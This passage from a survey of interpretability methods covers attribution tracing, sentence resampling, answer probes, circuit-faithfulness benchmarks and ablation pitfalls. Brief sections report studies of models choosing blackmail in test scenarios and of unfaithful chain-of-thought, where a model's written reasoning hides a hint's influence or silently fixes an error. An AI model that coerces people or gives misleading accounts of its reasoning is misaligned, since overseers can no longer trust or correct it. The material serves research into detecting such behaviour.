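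These repairs show that the features can change the next step, but they are weak evidence about why the model went wrong. A last-layer feature acts almost directly on the output, so switching it off may do little more than make "Multiply" less likely than the next most likely word, "Add". Zhao and colleagues call the study exploratory, and they don't report how often such repairs work, whether they damage correct steps, or how switching off other features of similar strength affects the output.

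### From the answer back to the prompt

A mistake can also start well before the step where it becomes visible, such as when the model misreads a number in the prompt. Finding its origin requires tracing the answer back through the text the model wrote. Token attribution methods, which score how much each earlier token contributed to an output, tend to stop before they reach the origin. Suppose the prompt says that Ann buys 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 2 pens. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12, 12 − 2 = 10" and answers 10. It can copy the answer from the last step, so most of the credit goes to that step. The prompt's numbers get little credit because they affect the answer mainly through the written steps.

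*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, which repeats the attribution to get past these steps. FlashTrace first scores how much each earlier token contributed to the answer. It then takes the tokens the model wrote as the new target, weights them by these scores, and scores what contributed to them.

Here are invented scores for Ann's pens, counting only the three numbers in the prompt and the two written results:

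| Pass | 3 | 4 | 2 | Written results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (from the answer) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| Second (from the written results) | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Third (from what remains) | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.10 |

Each pass counts only in proportion to the credit that was still on written tokens before it:

total = w₀ + ρ₀w₁ + ρ₀ρ₁w₂ + …

w₀, w₁ and w₂ are a prompt token's scores in successive passes, and ρ₀ and ρ₁ are the shares that went to written tokens in the first two passes. After two passes, the 2 has a total of 0.06 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.33, while the 3 has 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.155 because it is one step further from the answer. The third pass adds 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.162 to the 3, which brings its total to about 0.32. The 4 gets the same total as the 3.

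Within each pass, the score of a contribution Z to a target vector Y is

max(0, ‖Y‖ − ‖Y − Z‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. If Y is (3, −1) and Z is (2, 0), removing Z shrinks the sum from 4 to 2, so the score is 2.

FlashTrace is fast because it treats a whole span of text as one target. In an attention head, token j's contribution to token i is an attention weight times a vector that depends only on j. FlashTrace can therefore add up the weights for the whole span first and compute each vector once. For a span of 5,000 tokens, it took under 20 seconds, while the fastest competing method took over 38 minutes.

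### Testing FlashTrace

Pan and colleagues ran most of their tests on Qwen-3 8B. In one task, the prompt hides a chain of variable assignments among irrelevant text, so the relevant tokens are known. FlashTrace placed 51–76% of them in the top tenth of its ranking, against 17–25% for the best competing method. On ordinary problems, where the relevant tokens are unknown, the researchers deleted the highest-ranked prompt tokens in stages and measured how probable the model's original text remained. On this measure, where lower is better, FlashTrace scored 0.128 on a set of multi-hop questions and the best competitor scored 0.146, but on competition mathematics the two were almost equal (0.348 and 0.354).

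The repeated passes don't explain the gain on multi-hop questions. With a single pass, FlashTrace scored 0.127, and every further pass made the score slightly worse. A second measure, which also depends on the size of each token's score, improved only from 0.209 to 0.205 with one extra pass. Pan and colleagues nevertheless describe the improvement from recursion as significant. The extra passes may well matter more in the variable-tracking task, but the paper doesn't report a single-pass result for it. Their illustration of written steps absorbing the credit comes from one example, in which the share of relevant prompt tokens near the top of the ranking fell from 26% to 9% when the model wrote out its reasoning.

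All of these tests compare tokens in the prompt, so they check where the trace ends but not its route through the written steps. They also use only solutions with correct answers. FlashTrace could help find the origin of a wrong step, but Pan and colleagues haven't tested it for this.

### Replacing a sentence

Instead of tracing influence through the network, one can remove a sentence and let the model continue. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model, a version of Qwen trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They took ten difficult mathematics problems and used one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so that the model wrote something else in its place. They ignored replacements that meant nearly the same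 thing, then compared the final answers:

importance = KL(answers without the sentence ‖ answers with it)

The KL divergence is zero if the two sets of answers have the same distribution. Suppose 80% of continuations with the sentence answer 19 and 20% answer 20, and the shares are reversed without it. The importance is then 0.6 × ln 4, or about 0.83.

One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and each of the other four digits takes four binary digits. The model's early sentences led towards 20, which is the result of counting four binary digits for all five. The share of continuations with the right answer fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model switched to a plan of converting the number to decimal first. An older test, which interrupts the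 model after each sentence and forces it to answer, doesn't detect the effect of sentence 13 because the model hasn't yet done the planned calculation.

Across the 20 solutions, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more effect on the answer than sentences that did calculations. The forced-answer test gave the opposite result. The first result means that, for someone looking for the wrong step, a visible arithmetic mistake may matter less than an earlier choice of method.

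A sharp fall in correct continuations after a sentence shows that the sentence makes a wrong answer more likely. The sentence may still be true, since a true but unhelpful remark could also lead the model to a wrong answer. The method also misses mistakes that the model usually goes on to correct. It takes a lot of compute, since an average solution has 144 sentences and sampling 100 continuations for each comes to about 14,400 per solution.

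Bogdan and colleagues compared resampling with an internal test, in which they blocked all later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. The two methods agreed only loosely. Their average rank correlation was 0.20, rising to 0.34 for pairs of sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement is expected, because blocking attention measures direct effects, while resampling also includes indirect ones.

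Models also tend to bring back an idea after someone removes it, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, resampled repeatedly until the idea stayed out of the rest of the text. In tests of whether a model would resort to blackmail, they found that inserting handwritten sentences had little effect, while sentences with the same kind of message that the model had written itself in that context had much larger effects. Edits that don't fit the model's own text can make its reasoning look less important than it is.

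### When the text matches the computation

A map of the written steps describes the model's internal computation only if the answer depends on those steps and the text includes everything else that affected the answer. Either condition can fail while the other holds.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tested whether two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, reach an answer before their written reasoning reveals it. They trained probes to predict a model's final answer partway through the text, using activations combined from many tokens. Linear probes on single tokens did barely better than guessing. A separate language model classified whether the text up to the same point indicated an answer yet.

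On MMLU, which has mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probes could predict the final answer almost from the beginning, long before the reader could. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, probe and reader both started near chance and improved together, closely for DeepSeek-R1 and less so for GPT-OSS. When Boppana and colleagues stopped the models as soon as the probes were confident, they saved 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy, so on easy questions the models didn't need much of the later text, even to check an early answer. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) also found that the answer often became stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, in several families of reasoning models.

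A written solution can also affect the answer while leaving out an important cause. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They chose 40 questions on which the hint worked, and for each one picked a solution that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied the beginning of that solution into a prompt with no hint and let the model continue. The more they copied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

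The written steps therefore still carried the hint's influence after the hint was gone. Resampling would correctly identify these steps as causes of the answer, but someone reading the solution would not learn why the model wrote them. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning". The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, as the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes cases in which a model writes an incorrect step and later uses the correct value without mentioning the change, so some of the computation must have happened outside the text. This might explain some of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer despite a step marked as wrong. In those cases, the written error did not carry through to the answer.

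*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect mismatches between text and computation directly. Its method builds smaller attribution graphs from a few important tokens in each sentence, then compares how the sentences relate to one another in the graphs and in the model's activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it correctly classified 78% of solutions as faithful or unfaithful, compared with 68% for CRV. CRV also ran out of memory on two of the four datasets. However, people assigned the labels by applying written criteria to the solutions, so these scores measure agreement with human judgement, not with a known internal computation.

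## Testing the methods: the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Human judges can't see whether an explanation matches a model's internal computation, but researchers can test this by intervening on the model. They usually choose their own tasks and scores, so their results are hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) sets common tests for two kinds of claim. In the circuit track, a method has to find the components and connections that produce a behaviour. In the causal-variable track, it has to find where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the carry digit in addition.

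| Task | Example | Steps that depend on each other |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" (Mary) | Find the repeated name, then choose the other one |
| Arithmetic | The sum of 13 and 25 | Add the units, then carry into the tens |
| Multiple choice | A box is brown. Which letter stands for its colour? | Find the right option, then give its letter |
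| ARC | School science questions with four options | Varies with the question |
| RAVEL (second track only) | The continent Paris is on | One look-up is enough |

The models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues pair a model with a task only if the model gets at least 75% of the answers right.

None of the tasks was designed to require chaining two facts, as the Lennon question does. Some ARC questions may need such a chain, but the dataset doesn't label the steps. A high score is therefore little evidence that a method can follow three or four hops, put them in order or distinguish them from a shortcut. The 75% rule also means that the benchmark hardly tests whether a method can find where a computation fails.

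### Scoring a circuit

The main score is faithfulness. To measure it, researchers run the model on a prompt but replace everything outside the circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt, which has a different answer. They record m, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the counterfactual one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(corrupted)) / (m(full model) − m(corrupted))

The corrupted baseline replaces all of the model's activations with those from the counterfactual prompt. For the Lennon question, that prompt has "Halo" in place of "Imagine". Suppose the full model's logit for Yoko Ono is 5 higher than its logit for Jay-Z. With everything replaced, the model is in effect running on the "Halo" question, so the logit difference m is −5. If the circuit alone gives 3, its faithfulness is (3 + 5) / (5 + 5) = 0.8. An older version of the score leaves out the baseline and would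 give the same circuit 3/5 = 0.6.

Faithfulness can exceed 1 because a circuit may leave out components that work against the right answer. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a circuit in a small Pythia model with a faithfulness of 3.48. Such a circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, so it describes the model poorly.

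Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at nine circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model, and summarise the curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. If faithfulness were 1.5 over half the range and 0.5 over the other half, the CPR would be 1, but the CMD would be 0.5.

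Many of the leading methods use edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much patching each connection would change the output. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the counterfactual input and the original one. On IOI, EAP-IG had a CMD of 0.04 or less in all four models, while random circuits scored about 0.7. On the harder ARC questions, plain EAP did slightly better than EAP-IG (0.18 against 0.22).

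EAP-IG also scored a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 on IOI in Gemma-2 2B. These scores must come from different circuits, because a curve that averages 3.20 is on average at least 2.2 away from 1. CMD is the better guide for mapping a model's reasoning, because components that oppose the right answer are part of what the model does.

In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report the results that other teams had submitted by November 2025. Mondorf and colleagues averaged the scores of four discovery methods and got the highest CPR in all three cases they entered. Nikankin and colleagues changed how they chose connections and got very low CMDs on IOI, but on multiple choice in Llama their CMD was 0.45, against 0.14 for EAP-IG. No method had the best score in every case, and several teams tested only the smaller models.

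### Swapping one variable

The second track relies on causal abstraction. A researcher writes a simple procedure and claims that one of its variables corresponds to part of the network. If the claim is true, changing that part of the network should lead to the same answer as changing the variable in the procedure.

An interchange intervention tests the claim with two prompts. In 17 + 25, the units add up to 12, so the carry is 1, while in 13 + 24 the carry is 0. If the first sum took its carry from the second, the procedure would give 32. The researcher then replaces the supposed carry inside the model with the one from the second prompt and checks whether the model answers 32. Neither prompt has that answer, so copying the whole result can't produce it. The swap of 21 for 63 in Sonnet 4.5 used the same logic.

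The variable rarely occupies a whole activation vector, so methods convert the vector into new coordinates with a reversible function, swap some of those coordinates, and convert it back. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation to use as this function. The table gives the percentage of swaps that had the predicted effect in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers.

| What the method swaps | Continent of a city | Country of a city | Position of the right option | Carry |
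|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole vector | 53 | 47 | 46 | 35 |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 64 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Selected raw dimensions | 68 | 53 | 66 | 47 |
| Directions found by DAS | 75 | 58 | 77 | 54 |
| DAS with a simple nonlinear step in training | 84 | 70 | – | 53 |
| DAS with a small network in training | 83 | 70 | 81 | – |

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into features much as a transcoder does, but it is trained to reconstruct that same activation. Its features did worse than the activation's raw dimensions in every reported case, although researchers designed the features to be easier to interpret.

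The last two rows come from the 2025 submissions, which improved on DAS for facts about cities but not for the carry. Every method in the table scored lower on the carry than on the other variables. Even at the best layer, the carry swap worked only 65% of the time. The carry is the clearest example of an intermediate result in the benchmark, so these methods may do worse on multi-step reasoning than their average scores suggest.

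The gains from nonlinear training also need checking. Arad and colleagues cite work showing that a flexible enough conversion can find almost any variable, including ones the model doesn't contain. This is the same memorisation problem that linear probes have, and intervening on the model doesn't automatically solve it.

### Two routes to the same answer

Faithfulness shows whether a circuit is sufficient for a behaviour. Researchers use three further criteria:

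- **Necessity:** removing the circuit from the full model destroys the behaviour.
- **Completeness:** the circuit includes every route that matters. Removing any set of its parts from both the circuit and the full model should therefore affect them equally.
- **Minimality:** every part of the circuit contributes something.

These criteria can conflict when a model has a backup route. Suppose a model can infer Austin from Dallas either through Texas or by a direct association, and either route is enough on its own. The logit difference is 4 with both routes intact, 4 with only one, and 0 with neither.

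A circuit that contains only the direct route is minimal and has a faithfulness of (4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 1. But it isn't necessary, because the route through Texas takes over when the circuit is removed from the full model, leaving the score unchanged. It isn't complete either, because without the direct route the circuit scores 0 while the full model still scores 4.

A method that removes each route in turn from the intact model does even worse. It finds no effect either time, discards both routes and returns an empty circuit. A method that removes parts cumulatively keeps whichever route it tests last. A perfectly faithful circuit could thus omit Texas altogether and make a model that can reason in two hops look as if it had only a shortcut. (The two routes in Haiku seem to add to each other, in which case removing one should at least lower the score.)

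*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by searching for a circuit twice, once by corrupting a clean run and once by restoring a corrupted one. A connection is classified as one of several joint requirements if only the first search finds it, and as one of several alternatives if only the second does. Connections that both searches find contribute additively. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, removing one supposed alternative changed the output very little, as expected. The labels depend on the two searches returning circuits of similar size, since a much larger circuit from one search would put many connections in the wrong class.

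*MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) directly tested whether GPT-2 Small needs the circuits found for its behaviours. Khadka trained a program to find circuits for some behaviours, then applied it to seven new ones, including naming a country's capital. The circuits it found kept between 480 and 1,175 of about 32,000 connections. Removing those connections almost eliminated the behaviour, so a complete backup elsewhere in the model is unlikely. Random circuits of the same size failed to produce the behaviour. This comparison is an easier test for the found circuits to pass, because randomly chosen connections may form few unbroken paths from the prompt to the output.

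### Models with a known circuit

In the ring and tree tasks, researchers know the correct intermediate steps but not the mechanism a trained model uses to find them. To check whether a method finds the right circuit, they need a model whose mechanism they already know.

Tracr, a tool from 2023, provides such models by compiling a short program directly into a transformer's weights. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) examines a compiled model that calculates what share of the characters so far are x's. An attention head in the model's second layer uses one connection from the input only to get the positions of the characters. Earlier researchers had counted this connection as part of the true circuit, and three discovery methods had failed to recover all of that circuit.

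Miller and colleagues showed that the answer key was at fault. The discovery methods replaced activations with those from another prompt, which has the same positions, so replacing this connection could not affect the output. Setting it to zero would remove the position information and break the model. When they removed the connection from the answer key and had all three methods test individual connections, every method recovered the circuit perfectly. So even when researchers know every weight, the correct circuit depends on how they define removing a part.

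Compiled models are also tiny and unnaturally tidy. Gupta et al. (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained transformers to carry out a chosen procedure in chosen components, while preventing the other components from affecting the output. The resulting models are more realistic than Tracr's, and one of them performs IOI. Arad and colleagues include an InterpBench score alongside the scores on ordinary models:

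| Method | CMD on IOI, GPT-2 Small (lower is better) | Match with the known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual activations | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG on inputs | 0.03 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG on activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |

EAP with average activations has by far the worst CMD of the four real methods, but it comes second at recovering the known circuit. Reproducing a model's output is evidently different from identifying the right components. I would want more than this one comparison before trusting either ranking. A model trained to contain a neat circuit may be easier to analyse than a language model, and neither column involves a chain of facts.

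### What counts as removing a component

Miller and colleagues also reexamined the best-known circuit in a trained language model, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2023 for IOI in GPT-2 Small. The original test replaced whole components with their average activations at specified positions, and the circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference.

Small changes to this procedure had large effects on the score. Replacing individual connections instead of whole components raised the median well above 100%, even though the circuit is meant to describe connections. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered the score, as did replacing activations at every position. Miller and colleagues compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure.

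Even the order of averaging affects the score. Suppose the full model's logit for the right name exceeds its logit for the wrong name by 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, while the circuit's differences are 3 and 0.5. Averaging the differences first gives 3.5 / 4.1, or 85%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. A good average may therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on some prompts and fails on others.

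Both kinds of ablation are valid, but the choice also changes which task the circuit has to explain, so the two scores measure different things. Suppose the Lennon and Beyoncé prompts differ only in the song. If researchers replace the activations outside the circuit with those from the other prompt, the circuit needn't include the parts that recognise a question about a spouse. If they set the outside activations to zero, the circuit has to include those parts too.

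These results date from 2024. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues made scores more comparable by fixing the counterfactual for every prompt, though they did not show that their choice was the best one. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) describe a software library that reports six checks instead of one score. They credit Miller and colleagues with showing that the ablation can reverse the ranking of discovery methods, but the main experiments in Miller and colleagues' paper show large changes in scores, which is a weaker result.

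### Pathways that are normally inactive

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, showed in 2023 that patching part of a vector can mislead researchers, because the patch can produce the predicted change in the answer by activating a pathway that the model wasn't using.

In the earlier example, an MLP has two hidden entries, and nothing reads the second. If the first entry is 0 for both songs, the vectors are (0, 1) for "Imagine" and (0, −1) for "Halo".

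1. A researcher searches for a direction whose replacement makes the "Halo" run answer Yoko Ono, and finds the diagonal (1, 1).
2. The two vectors differ by (0, 2), and the part of this difference along the diagonal is (1, 1).
3. Adding (1, 1) to the "Halo" vector gives (1, 0).
4. The first entry is now 1, a value it had in neither original run. If that value happens to favour Yoko Ono, the patch succeeds.

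The diagonal combines an entry that distinguishes the songs with an entry that can affect the answer, but no single entry does both. Two checks reveal the problem. Replacing the whole vector gives (0, 1), which leaves the output unchanged. Replacing only the entry that later components use also leaves the output unchanged, because that entry was 0 in both runs.

Makelov and colleagues found such a direction on IOI, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the known circuit, and found others in factual recall. They also found a direction in the residual stream that did carry the position of a name, and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that the residual stream is less prone to the illusion than an MLP's hidden layer, which has many directions that the MLP's output matrix ignores.

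*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) objects that this definition of an illusion is too broad, because some explanations that researchers would accept also meet it. It attributes the practical examples largely to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The dispute is partly about interpretation, because a component could contain two real signals that normally cancel, and a patch that changes only one of them would also look like an illusion. Makelov and colleagues accept this possibility but consider it unlikely in so many layers.

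Liu and Chen's 2026 experiments suggest that the risk varies between models and tasks. A direction found by optimisation therefore needs the two checks above, at least when it lies inside an MLP.

### More than one circuit that fits

More than one explanation may fit the same behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) studied networks small enough to test every candidate explanation. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, that one circuit could have several interpretations, and that several algorithms could pass the tests of causal abstraction.

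The Dallas example is a simple case of this, since the route through Texas and the direct route are both perfectly faithful. Chen and colleagues' double search would recover both routes, but it wouldn't help if two different procedures predicted the same result for every swap. Researchers would then have to find a prompt or an intervention for which the procedures predict different results, or report both procedures.

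A circuit can also change with the sample of prompts. For Nikankin and colleagues, some connections seemed to help on one sample and hurt on another, so they resampled the data repeatedly and discarded connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign. This filtering may explain part of their low CMDs. Seth and colleagues, however, describe circuits from the EAP family as highly stable when the data change. Both findings could be right if the strongest components are stable and the weaker connections vary.

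Stability is still no guarantee of correctness. A method that always overlooks redundant routes will overlook them on every sample.

### Hypothesis tests and intervals

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turns the criteria for a good circuit into three formal tests. The first tests whether the circuit outperforms the full model about as often as it underperforms it. The second tests whether what remains after removing the circuit carries no information about the full model's performance. The third tests whether each connection in the circuit matters more than connections added at random. Circuits that researchers had built into models met these standards, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees.

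Shi and colleagues also proposed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones. Even the strict tests have gaps, since a circuit that greatly overshoots on half the prompts and undershoots on the other half would pass the first of them.

Ordinary tests also assume that researchers fix the number of prompts in advance. In practice, researchers often look at the results, run more prompts if the score is unclear, and stop when it looks good, which makes a good score more likely to occur by chance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) proposes confidence intervals that remain valid however often researchers check the results.

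For a score between 0 and 1, the simplest interval with a fixed number of prompts n and an error rate δ is

average ± √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 2,000 prompts and an error rate δ of 5%, the interval is ±0.030. To allow for checking the result after every prompt, Asiaee divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth one a share of 6δ / (π²n²). This widens the interval at 2,000 prompts to ±0.070.

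A second method narrows the interval by treating the test as a series of bets. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets that the value is wrong. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, the method rules that value out. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the money grows that much at most 5% of the time, no matter when the gambler stops. When scores vary little from prompt to prompt, the method rules out wrong values quickly. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it reduced the interval from about ±0.070 to ±0.005.

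Researchers may also want to run more tests on prompts or interventions where the circuit seems to fail. Asiaee allows this by weighting the results so that the average still describes the intended population. If such tests make up 10% of the intended population but 37% of the sample, each counts 0.10 / 0.37 = 0.27 times, and each of the others counts 0.90 / 0.63 = 1.43 times. In one experiment, this kind of sampling raised the number of tests needed to confirm a high score from 64 to 131, so it is more useful for finding failures.

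The guarantee covers one stated quantity, so researchers who compare 20 circuits and report the best need a further correction, such as an error rate of 0.25% for each circuit instead of 5%. The interval also depends on the chosen intervention. In an experiment on a small image classifier, one simplified version of the network agreed with the original 98% of the time when Asiaee swapped each unit with probability 0.1, but only 56% of the time when the probability was 0.5.

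Asiaee's IOI results also show that a precise score may reveal little about earlier steps. Asiaee restored parts of the circuit in corrupted runs and measured how much of the original behaviour returned, counting any overshoot as full recovery. The complete circuit of 13 attention heads recovered 97.2%, and three of those heads alone recovered 96.4%. These three heads move the chosen name towards the output, so their restored activations already contain the results of earlier computation. On a two-hop question, restoring only the components that output "Yoko Ono" could score as well as restoring the whole circuit, even though it would leave out the components that identified Lennon.
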